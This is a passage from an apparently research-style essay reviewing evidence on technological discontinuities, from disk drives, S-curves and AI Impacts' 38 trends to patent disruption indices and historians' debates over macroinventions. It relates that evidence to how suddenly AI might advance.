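| **Basic ideas behind the parts change** | Modular: a telephone gets a digital dial | Radical: air conditioning replaces fans |

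Their main evidence came from makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that position a circuit pattern over a silicon wafer so that light can transfer the pattern onto the wafer. The industry went through several generations of machines, and established companies usually did badly with the next generation even when they invested heavily in it.

Kasper Instruments, for example, led the market for contact aligners, in which the mask carrying the pattern touches the wafer. Proximity aligners hold the mask a tiny distance away. They use similar parts, but these must interact in new ways to control the gap accurately. Kasper's engineers examined a successful proximity aligner made by Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own machine.

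Henderson and Clark argued that companies build knowledge of a product's architecture into their organisation. Separate teams work on separate parts and share only the information that mattered in earlier designs. This routine saves time until the connections between parts change, but then it stops people from noticing the change. So the amount of new technology in a product is a poor guide to how much trouble it will cause these companies.

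### Disruption without a jump

Clayton Christensen introduced the idea of "disruptive" technology to explain how inferior products beat good ones, although the word suggests a sudden leap. His main example in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) was the computer disk drive. Of the 17 companies that made disk drives in 1976, all except IBM's disk drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. Another 129 companies entered during this period, and 109 of them failed.

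Technical progress in disk drives was very fast but fairly regular over the whole period. Engineers could store 0.05 megabits on a square inch of disk in 1967 and 1,100 megabits in 1995, so density doubled about every two years. Most established companies could keep up, but many struggled when customers outside their usual market began to buy smaller drives. Christensen's comparison of two drives from 1981 shows that the newer one had few advantages for existing customers.

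| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Minicomputers | Desktop computers |
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

The smaller drive held a sixth as much data, took five times as long to find it and cost four times as much per megabyte. It was worse by the measures minicomputer makers cared about. But it was light and cheap enough for a desktop computer, so its makers could sell it for that use while they improved it.

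Suppose that the capacity of small drives grows by 50% a year, while minicomputer users need 60 megabytes at first and 25% more each year. The small drive will meet their needs after about ten years. The makers of large drives may then lose their customers within a few years, although neither growth rate has changed. An abrupt break would appear in a graph of market share but not in one of capacity.

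Christensen distinguished such disruptive innovation from sustaining innovation, which improves a product in ways that existing customers already value. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh, quotes a description of sustaining innovation as "the year-by-year improvements that all good companies grind out". King and Baatartogtokh identified four elements of the theory: established companies steadily improve their products, the products become better than customers need, the companies could respond to the newcomer but don't, and they fail as a result. Experts on the 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples judged that only seven contained all four elements.

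Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, found that disruption is "not a given" because old and new technologies can coexist for a long time. Companies can avoid disruption by targeting customers who use both. Christensen's disk drives are still a sound example of disruption without a performance jump, but they are weak evidence about how often disruption happens.

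### S-curves and the evidence for steps

In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), the consultant Richard Foster explained both slow beginnings and sudden replacement by arguing that a technology's performance follows an S-curve as a company puts more effort into it. Early research produces little because engineers are still learning what works. Progress then speeds up sharply, and finally slows as the technology approaches a physical limit. A new technology typically performs worse than the old one at first, but improves faster and overtakes it, and companies that keep investing in the old one lose.

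A common equation for an S-curve is

P = L/(1 + e^(−k(t−m)))

Here P is performance, L is its upper limit, k determines how steep the curve is, and m is the moment when performance reaches half its limit. Foster plotted performance against effort, but if effort is constant we can let t stand for time. Performance then grows at the rate k·(1 − P/L). If k is 0.4, performance grows by about 40% a year at 1% of its limit, 20% at half its limit and 4% at 90% of its limit.

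The percentage growth rate of this curve falls from the beginning, although the absolute gains increase until the midpoint. So the steep part of an S-curve looks like an acceleration but is not superexponential growth. A series of S-curves can still produce steady or rising growth. If a new technology with ten times the previous one's limit arrives every ten years, performance grows by about 26% a year in the long run. For the long-run growth rate to rise, new technologies must arrive more and more often or raise the limit by ever larger factors.

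Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve in "Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation" (2005). They complained that much of the earlier evidence was scattered and relied on circular definitions. If every renewed burst of progress is called a new technology, for example, each technology will appear to level off just before its successor arrives. Sood and Tellis instead distinguished technologies by their scientific principles, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs count as different technologies however their performance develops.

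They collected performance histories for 14 technologies in four markets. They measured outdoor lighting by the light it produces per watt, computer memory by how much data fits in a given area, and monitors and printers by their resolution. If the standard account were right, each technology would follow one S-curve, and a new technology would start below the old one, cross it once and stay above it.

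The histories contradicted this account. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, often more than once, so the path looked more like a staircase than a single S. The performance curves of rival technologies crossed several times in some cases and never in others. A later working paper, *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010), describes how gas-discharge lighting regained the lead in performance after almost 20 years.

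A company that mistakes a flat stretch for the end of an S-curve may therefore abandon a technology too early. If it also cuts research, progress will stop and the forecast will seem correct. Sood and Tellis ask whether the curve is a law or a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the subtitle of *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), an earlier working paper that covers 23 technologies.

The staircase is partly a result of how people measure performance. The best printer on sale improves only when somebody releases a better one, so even steady progress in the laboratory will look like a series of steps. The same is true of the largest cement kiln or the most capable aircraft in Tushman and Anderson's study. Product releases can't easily explain very long flat periods in a competitive market, but they make it hard to tell how abruptly the underlying technology improved.

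Sood and Tellis later worked with other researchers on a forecasting model called Step and Wait, which predicts when a technology will next improve and by how much. They compared it with other models on 25 technologies and found that it predicted performance better than traditional growth curves. They also found that Moore's law did not hold for all technologies, even within a single market.

### Slow technical change that looks sudden

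In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) argues that gradual and abrupt accounts of technological change can both be right about the same technology. He compares technological change to speciation, in which part of a population enters a new environment and develops into a separate species. In his view, the critical event is the use of an existing technology for a new purpose, which may require little change to the technology itself.

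The new users have different requirements, so they value features that the old users ignored. They may also have much more money to spend, which speeds up development. The technology then becomes quite different from the original version, and may spread to other markets and displace older products there. To companies in those markets, its arrival seems sudden, even though it may have been developing elsewhere for decades.

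Levinthal illustrates this with the history of wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's experiments in the 1880s to modern wireless telephones. Hertz needed equipment that could produce and detect electromagnetic waves in a laboratory. Guglielmo Marconi used similar equipment to send telegraph messages, for which range mattered most, and found customers among shipping companies because no cable could reach a moving ship. Later uses, such as carrying voices, led to different equipment. Engineers started each time with existing technology, but the new use changed what they tried to achieve.

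The history fits Levinthal's argument well, but one case can't show how common this pattern is. The rotary kiln, for example, made cement for much the same purposes as the upright kiln, so its effect on the American industry did not depend on a new use for cement. His argument is more convincing as a warning that a sudden rise in sales, or the collapse of an old industry, does not establish that the technology itself improved suddenly.

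### Applying this research to FOOM

This field is most useful to people interested in FOOM for what it shows about how companies respond to a technological discontinuity. Tushman and Anderson's results bear on whether the change would be local. If a new AI method builds on the skills of existing AI companies, we should expect one of them to introduce it and the industry to become more stable. If it makes those skills much less valuable, a newcomer is more likely to introduce it. The period of rival designs also counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's expectation that one project would keep a decisive lead, because the original breakthroughs in Anderson and Tushman's study never became the dominant design.

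But rivals need time to copy an idea, hire staff and build factories. In the industries these scholars studied, people designed every new generation of technology, and the competition lasted for years. If an AI system could improve itself enormously within days, others might have no chance to respond. The historical pattern is therefore more relevant to AI progress over several years than to the fastest versions of FOOM.

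The field is less helpful about the size and frequency of discontinuities. Ehrnberg critically reviewed the subject in *On the Definition and Measurement of Technological Discontinuities* (1995). Some researchers define a discontinuity by its effect on performance, others by its effect on companies' skills or on the market. The 5.25-inch drive would count as a discontinuity by its effect on the market but not by its capacity, so estimates of frequency depend heavily on the definition. Also, if we define discontinuities by the damage they do to established companies, we can't then treat that damage as a finding about them.

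In his doctoral thesis, *Linking Increasing Returns to Industry-level Change*, Obren (2006) tried to compare directly how often breaks occurred, using the histories of nine industries, including airlines, shipping, software and electricity. Breaks were more frequent in industries with increasing returns, where, for example, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. They were also more frequent for about 20 years after a competence-destroying change and 10 years after a competence-enhancing one.

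If this result holds more widely, one break makes another more likely. But the same outside cause, such as a new scientific discovery, could also produce several breaks close together. Nine industries are too few to settle the matter, and Obren thought his evidence linking increasing returns to the type of change was unreliable.

Most other studies in this field began with industries already known for dramatic change, so we can't use them to estimate how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. To estimate that, researchers need to choose technologies without regard to whether they jumped, and compare each one with its own past rate of progress.

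## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) compares 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, with their own past progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, kept updating the investigation until 2020. It wanted to know how often other technologies had jumped, as a starting point for judging whether AI might. But it deliberately looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped, which limits what we can conclude from its figures about technology in general.

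### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts (2019) describes the method, which has five main steps:

1. **Collect candidates.** The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by offering a bounty, asking on Facebook and Quora, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They never finished examining about fifty of these.
2. **Choose a metric.** One invention can improve several things. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, the researchers considered both the weight of cotton a person could clean in a day and the cost of cleaning it. They preferred metrics with usable historical data.
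3. **Work out the past rate.** For each new figure, a researcher decides whether earlier progress looks linear or exponential, and when the current trend began. The past rate is the average progress over that period.
4. **Convert the new figure into years.** The researchers calculate how long the past rate would have taken to produce the same progress, and subtract the time that actually passed.
5. **Judge how clear the trend was.** If the earlier figures are sparse or erratic, a surprising new one may mean little. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend.

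In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if at least 100.

A jump's size in years depends on how fast the metric was rising before it. If the metric had been rising by 20 units a year, the same move from 600 to 800 would be only five years ahead of the trend and wouldn't count. A modest invention in a stagnant field can rank above a major one in a fast-moving field.

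Metrics that start from zero don't fit this method. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. The first one made counts as infinitely many years of progress, because the number of such scooters had never risen before. AI Impacts sets these cases aside, which matters for AI because it may do things no machine has done before. But the group argues that any important new ability should also cause a jump in some older and broader metric, such as how well people can turn resources into profit.

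### What the investigation found

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with any jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

The 14 large, robust jumps came from ten events, because one event can affect several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

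| Event | Metric | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
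| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and Grace explains why this kind of record is prone to jumps. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ships until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By 1919, the first aircraft to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual progress appeared in the record all at once. Somebody who followed aircraft as well as ships could have predicted the jump. The same is true of missiles, which have to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

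Jumps were much more common in product features, which are desirable but aren't the main purpose of most of the work in a field, than in other metrics. The 16 trends that AI Impacts classified as product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. A single determined buyer or engineer can push a feature far ahead, as Isambard Kingdom Brunel did with the *Great Eastern*, a ship that lost money for years. If this pattern applies to AI, we should expect more jumps in the size of models than in how useful they are.

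Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend but only 1.4% of new data points. Grace concluded that jumps are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

Grace also noticed that jumps often accompany a lasting change in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconduction had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after YBa2Cu3O7 was discovered. Grace suggests that a jump may therefore be a sign that more fast progress will follow, but says somebody should check this before relying on it. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because the first figures after growth speeds up will be ahead of the old trend.

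### Nuclear weapons, chess programs and AlexNet

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match the explosion from one kilogram of each. Before nuclear weapons, this number had risen from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, another eleven doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every 500 years, these would have taken about 5,500 years, and AI Impacts' more exact figures give about 7,000. Other reasonable assumptions about the trend still give more than 3,000.

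The same weapons may not have improved explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, not counting development, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb.

Nuclear weapons are a common analogy for sudden progress in AI, but Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns that the analogy confuses the chain reaction with the jump in explosive power. Yudkowsky uses it to refer to the chain reaction, in which a pile of uranium goes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive. The jump in explosive power seems to have happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. So the 7,000-year jump is evidence that a new physical principle can cause a jump, but not that a feedback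 loop can.

Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation had a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the ratings that a Swedish association gives to chess programs after thousands of games on standard hardware. The best program's rating rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, put it four years ahead of the trend, partly because the association introduced faster computers for the tests. The ratings cover ordinary chess programs and leave out Deep Blue, the specially built IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

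The other AI case is AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling images and led many researchers to adopt the same approach. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while the winning entries mislabelled 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend if we use the error rate, four if we use its logarithm, and six if we use 1 divided by the error rate.

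AlexNet is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth, because the contest had only two earlier results. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in the year between them. Even a program that labelled every image correctly would have been less than ten years ahead of that trend, so a substantial jump was impossible on this metric. The chess record is more informative because it is much longer, but both records end before today's language models.

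### Why the rates are an upper bound

Large, robust jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The share among all technologies is probably lower, because people mostly suggested technologies they already thought were sudden. AI Impacts calls its figures "a loose upper bound".

The bound is loose for several reasons. AI Impacts followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods. It counted few jumps before 1800, a period with scarce data. The number of trends is also somewhat arbitrary, since researchers can define many similar metrics for the same technology. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser caused a jump in every measure of structure height that AI Impacts examined.

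The group's experience also suggests that looking for famous examples is a poor way to find jumps. Many of the suggested technologies turned out to have progressed smoothly. Penicillin, for example, caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. The researchers found other jumps where they weren't particularly looking for them.

### Changing the curve or the metric

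AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is linear or exponential. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the group shows how much depends on this choice. The largest British warships grew slowly until about 1800 and then faster and faster. If we treat the later growth as exponential, the tonnage of record-breaking ships has eleven jumps of at least ten years, and their weight has six. But the tonnage also fits a hyperbolic curve:

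tonnage = (1/(c·year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. No warship was more than ten years ahead of this curve. The jump in tonnage made by the *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship, falls from 416 years to 11.

This doesn't establish that warships improved smoothly. The curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so a ship launched in 1860 could be at most about nine years ahead of it, however large the ship was. The curve also predicted arbitrarily large ships by 1869, and nobody built them. We can usually remove jumps from a rising trend by choosing a steep enough curve, but we then need some reason to believe the curve.

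In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere found a similar problem in records for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth was one year ahead of the trend if we assume that travel time falls by the same number of hours each year, but 27.5 years ahead if we assume it falls by the same percentage. The percentage makes more sense here, because subtracting a fixed number of hours each year would eventually make the travel time negative.

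The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of curve. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. A ship took more than a week, but it was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts measured the time to send 140 characters and found a jump of more than two thousand years, but it would have found no jump for a long report.

### Sempere's base rates

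Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates how common jumps are in general, using a list compiled for other purposes. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous.

Of the 50 technologies, he thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", including those in aviation, printing and radar, which gives a base rate of 24%. He guessed that about a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for a large, robust jump, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to about 10%. If a technology has a jump, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at about 1%.

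Sempere's approach is useful mainly because it includes technologies such as calendars and roller coasters, which people looking for sudden progress would ignore. Its main weakness is that he judged each case himself, usually without measuring anything. He suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, but he also thinks AI Impacts' test excludes real jumps with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

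A reply from AI Impacts provides a partial check. The group had investigated eight of the technologies on Sempere's list, seven of which he considered plausible big discontinuities. It had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same share of his 12 big cases held up, about 5 of the 50 technologies would have such a jump, close to his estimate. But seven cases are too few to estimate the true share reliably, and the group points out that some of his categories are very broad. Robotics, for example, includes many technologies, and a jump in any of them could count.

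For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a jump to about 30%, with a chance of 2% a year if there is a jump at all. He said he had no principled way of making this adjustment. He also noted that the base rate may only apply while humans do the research, so it is least useful for FOOM, the scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself.

One reader objected that the distinction between sudden and gradual progress is almost useless, because a researcher with enough archives, hindsight and metrics can find something that rose smoothly before almost any event, including the Industrial Revolution. A few specialists may have watched that metric rise for years without knowing what it would lead to. The reader proposed asking instead whether the change was sudden for other large groups and the way they make decisions. For example, shipbuilding may have progressed gradually in Europe and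 still have brought sudden change to the Aztecs.

Sempere replied that he had not searched for smooth metrics. He counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it in several steps during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and German submarines soon became much less effective. This answers the objection to his own estimate but not to the general idea of continuity, since trying more metrics also makes it easier to find a jump. Both problems arose in the discussion of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but its error in predicting text was roughly what researchers expected for a model of that size. Choosing the metric before looking at the data and reporting every metric tried would each prevent much of this.

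A reader might instead ask how often technologies surprise people, which governments may care about more. But a technology can surprise outsiders without improving suddenly, as Levinthal argued of wireless communication.

### How large a surprise to expect

AI Impacts leaves it to a researcher's judgment whether a new figure is far enough from the trend to be surprising. Statisticians have tried to calculate this for the cost of technologies. In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues published "Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress", which uses cost and production data for 62 technologies. They tested several rules, including two well-known ones:

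- **Moore's law**, in its general form: the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.
- **Wright's law:** the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

They used hindcasting. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with what happened. *Technological Parasitism* (2019), a paper about measuring technological advances, quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), confirms that the difference is small. In the vast majority of cases, both rules erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This suggests that unexpected changes in production did not cause most surprises in cost, since Wright's law would have allowed for those changes.

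Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how wrong such forecasts should be. They applied Moore's law to 53 technologies but added random shocks. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. In the simplest version of this model, the variance of the forecast error is

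K²·(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which has a larger effect the further ahead we forecast. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows shocks to be correlated, so that one unusually good year tends to be followed by another, which widens the range further.

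We can use the formula to check what a ten-year jump means. Suppose a technology's yearly shocks are typically 15% and we estimate its trend from 20 past changes. The table shows how far ahead of the trend the technology would be in the luckiest 1 case in 40, without any breakthrough.

| Average fall in cost | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 3 years ahead | 11 years ahead |
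| 2% a year | 15 years ahead | 57 years ahead |

If a technology's cost normally falls by 2% a year, one unusually good year can look like a substantial discontinuity. A faster-moving technology can also appear to jump if its data points are ten years apart. Many of the 68 jumps that AI Impacts found but didn't consider robust could be of this kind. Ordinary variation is much less likely to explain jumps equal to several hundred years of progress at the previous rate, unless the trend was almost flat or the records are very poor.

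Farmer and Lafond found that, after adjusting for how volatile each technology was, the forecast errors for all 53 technologies followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore say how surprising a new figure is, not just how many years early it came. But a model can describe ordinary errors well and still underestimate very rare ones. Cost data also tend to cover technologies that lasted long enough for someone to keep records. They would miss a jump like that of nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper per unit of explosive power.

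### Breakthroughs in patents and papers

Performance data exist for only a small share of technologies, so some economists and sociologists look for breakthroughs in patents and scientific papers, which exist for almost all modern ones.

Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy did this with the text of American patents from 1840 onwards in "Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run" (2021). They compared the words in each patent with those in earlier and later patents, giving more weight to terms that had been rare until then. A patent is important, in their sense, if it differs from what came before but resembles what came after:

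importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

For example, a patent that is three times as similar to later patents as to earlier ones scores 3, while one that describes a familiar device in familiar terms scores about 1. The highest-scoring patents count as breakthroughs. They cluster in the 1880s, led by electricity and transport; in the 1920s and 1930s, led by chemicals and electricity; and after 1980, led by computers and communications. The method works for the nineteenth century, when patents did not yet list citations systematically. But because breakthroughs are defined by their rank, it can show only when they were most common, not how many there were in absolute terms.

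The CD index, which the sociologists Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, uses citations instead of words. It measures whether later authors who cite a work also cite the earlier works it was based on. If they cite only the new work, it has apparently replaced its predecessors. If they cite both, it has added to them. The formula is

CD = (A − B)/(A + B + C)

A is the number of later works that cite only the new work, B is the number that cite both it and its predecessors, and C is the number that cite only the predecessors. If six works cite only the new work, one cites both, and three cite only the predecessors, the index is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The index runs from −1, for a work that only consolidates earlier ones, to 1, for a work that completely displaces them.

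Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in "Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time" (2023). They calculated each score from citations in the work's first five years. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78% for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the average fell largely because researchers published many more works that built on existing ones.

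Several groups have since argued that the fall is partly or wholly an artefact:

- **Missing references.** Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a work with no recorded references automatically scores 1 as soon as anybody cites it, because the data contain no predecessors that could also be cited. Such records are more common in the early years, and without them the authors found that most of the decline disappeared.
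- **Longer reference lists.** Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2024) argued that authors now cite more works, so they are more likely to cite a paper's predecessors along with it. The score then falls even if the research is just as original.
- **Missing early patents.** Jeffrey Macher and colleagues (2024) noted that the patent data left out citations to patents from before 1976, which makes the oldest patents in the sample look too disruptive. The decline was much smaller after they corrected for this.

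Park, Leahey and Funk replied to Holst and colleagues in 2025. They reported that the decline remains statistically significant when they exclude works without references, and that Holst and colleagues' dataset contained nearly three times as many such works as theirs. Their original article had also tested for changes in citation habits by comparing real citations with randomly rearranged ones. These points make it plausible that average scores fell somewhat. But statistical significance is easy to reach with millions of papers, so it doesn't show that the decline was as large as the article that became famous for it reported.

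Even a perfect measure of novelty in documents would not measure jumps in performance. AlexNet changed how a whole field did its research, but its error rate was only three to six years ahead of the trend. Chipmakers have replaced one manufacturing method after another to keep Moore's law going, so a series of new ideas can produce steady progress. A jump can also happen with little novelty. Grace suggests that a weapon like the Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before the German army wanted one. Such projects may also be secret, leaving no public documents to analyse.

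Both methods also need years of later documents before they can give a score, so nobody can use them to spot a jump while it is happening. They can help historians find inventions worth studying, and researchers could then check whether performance jumped when those inventions came into use.

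## Historians on sudden and gradual technological change

Historians of technology have disagreed for about a century over whether inventions are leaps or the last of many small steps. Economic historians have a similar dispute about growth, especially about whether the Industrial Revolution broke with the past. The two disputes are separate, though people often treat them as one, because engineers can learn to do something new decades before it has much effect on what an economy produces.

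### Inventions as accumulations of small steps

The American sociologist William Ogburn did much to found the gradualist tradition. According to a memorial from the Society for the History of Technology, he drew up a list of "great questions" early in his career, including whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces. In 1922, he and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor, though nobody can know it in advance.

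Some famous inventions had more than one inventor. Brian Potter recounts, in a passage on the blog (Roughly) Daily, that Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites two historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison.

Ogburn's collaborator S. Colum Gilfillan studied the history of the ship. In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who believes in technological leaps, accepts Gilfillan's account that sailing ships became cheaper, safer and more durable between 1450 and 1800 without any radical change in planking or rigging. In *The Sociology of Invention* (1935), Gilfillan also estimated that inventions take more than two centuries on average, so a patent date marks only one event in a long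 process. His averages were 176 years from the first idea to the first working machine or patent, then another 24 to practical use, 14 to commercial success and 12 to important use.

The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher gave individual insight a larger role. In the 1954 edition of *A History of Mechanical Inventions*, he described four steps in invention. Somebody notices a problem, the necessary materials and knowledge come together, somebody has the insight that solves it, and others revise the solution until it works well. An important invention combines many such sequences, so it contains many small leaps.

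George Basalla made the most general case for continuity in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), arguing that every new artefact descends from older ones. He traced Eli Whitney's cotton gin to an Indian device that squeezes out the seeds with rollers, and barbed wire to the thorny hedges that American farmers planted as fences. He thought people see breaks partly because they forget these ancestors and partly because they confuse a change in technology with the social upheaval that follows it.

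Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence for gradualism than it first appears. Ogburn and Thomas listed inventions that several people made, but we would also need to know how many had only one inventor. *Progression of the Inevitable* concedes that a convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once. A more basic problem is that their list doesn't show how large a step each invention was. If a scientific advance makes a large step possible, several people may take it at once.

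A historian can believe that every invention is a small step and still expect progress to accelerate. Ogburn expected inventions to multiply faster and faster because inventors combine existing ones. Doubling the number of existing inventions from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

### Mokyr's macroinventions

Mokyr agrees that most inventions are small improvements to known techniques, which he calls microinventions. But he thinks they eventually run into diminishing returns unless somebody occasionally finds something radically new, which he calls a macroinvention. A macroinvention has to be novel, work, and leave room for further improvement, though he says an exact criterion is hard to define.

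The steam engine is his main example. Until the eighteenth century, people got heat from fire and motion from animals, wind and water, but had no practical way to turn controlled heat into work. Denis Papin built a prototype in 1690, in which heating and cooling moved a piston up and down. Thomas Newcomen produced the first successful engine in 1712, and mine owners used such engines to pump out water. The engines used enormous amounts of fuel until James Watt added a separate condenser in 1765.

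Mokyr allows a macroinvention to take several steps, provided there are few enough to "preserve some sense of discontinuous change", which brings him close to Usher's view. The 22 years between Papin and Newcomen are a short time in the history of energy but a long time in an engineer's career, so whether they count as a leap is a matter of judgment.

In *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990), Mokyr borrowed the term "punctuated equilibria" from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who proposed in 1972 that species change little for long periods and then change quickly in short bursts. He also likened Newcomen's engine to what the biologist Richard Goldschmidt called a hopeful monster, a mutant that founds a new species. Goldschmidt had in mind a leap within a single generation, which resembles a jump above trend. A burst in the fossil record, however,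 can last thousands of years and consist of ordinary small changes, so it resembles a fast but continuous rise.

Mokyr's own examples show that an invention's economic effect is only loosely related to how radical the idea is, so a macroinvention can have less effect than a modest idea.

| Invention | Novelty of the idea | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, 1712 | Radical | Very large, but mostly much later |
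| Machines for spinning cotton, 1765–1779 | Radical | Very large |
| Henry Cort's process for making wrought iron, 1784 | Modest | Very large |
| Jacquard loom, controlled by punched cards, 1804 | Radical | Fairly small |
| Hot-air balloon, 1783 | Radical | Very small |

Mokyr argues that Cort's process may have been the most indispensable invention of the period, because industry had no substitute for iron. The balloon let people fly for the first time but never had much commercial use. Counting radical ideas is therefore a poor way to estimate how much an economy will change.

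### The turbojet and the limits of the propeller

In *The origins of the turbojet revolution*, the historian Edward Constant (1980) described engineers who looked for a radical alternative while the existing technology was still improving. Piston engines and propellers worked well in the 1930s and were getting better, but science implied that they would fail at speeds no ordinary aircraft had yet reached. Constant called this a presumptive anomaly, meaning a failure that engineers infer from theory before it happens.

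The inference drew on aerodynamic theory from the 1920s, which suggested that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly much faster than existing ones, and on the fact that a propeller loses efficiency when its tips approach the speed of sound. The tips always move faster than the aircraft. For example, the tips of a propeller that is three metres across and turns 25 times a second rotate at about 530 miles per hour. With the aircraft's forward motion included, they move through the air at about 550 miles per hour when the aircraft flies at 150. When it flies at 500, they move at about 730, which is above the speed of sound at high altitude (roughly 660).

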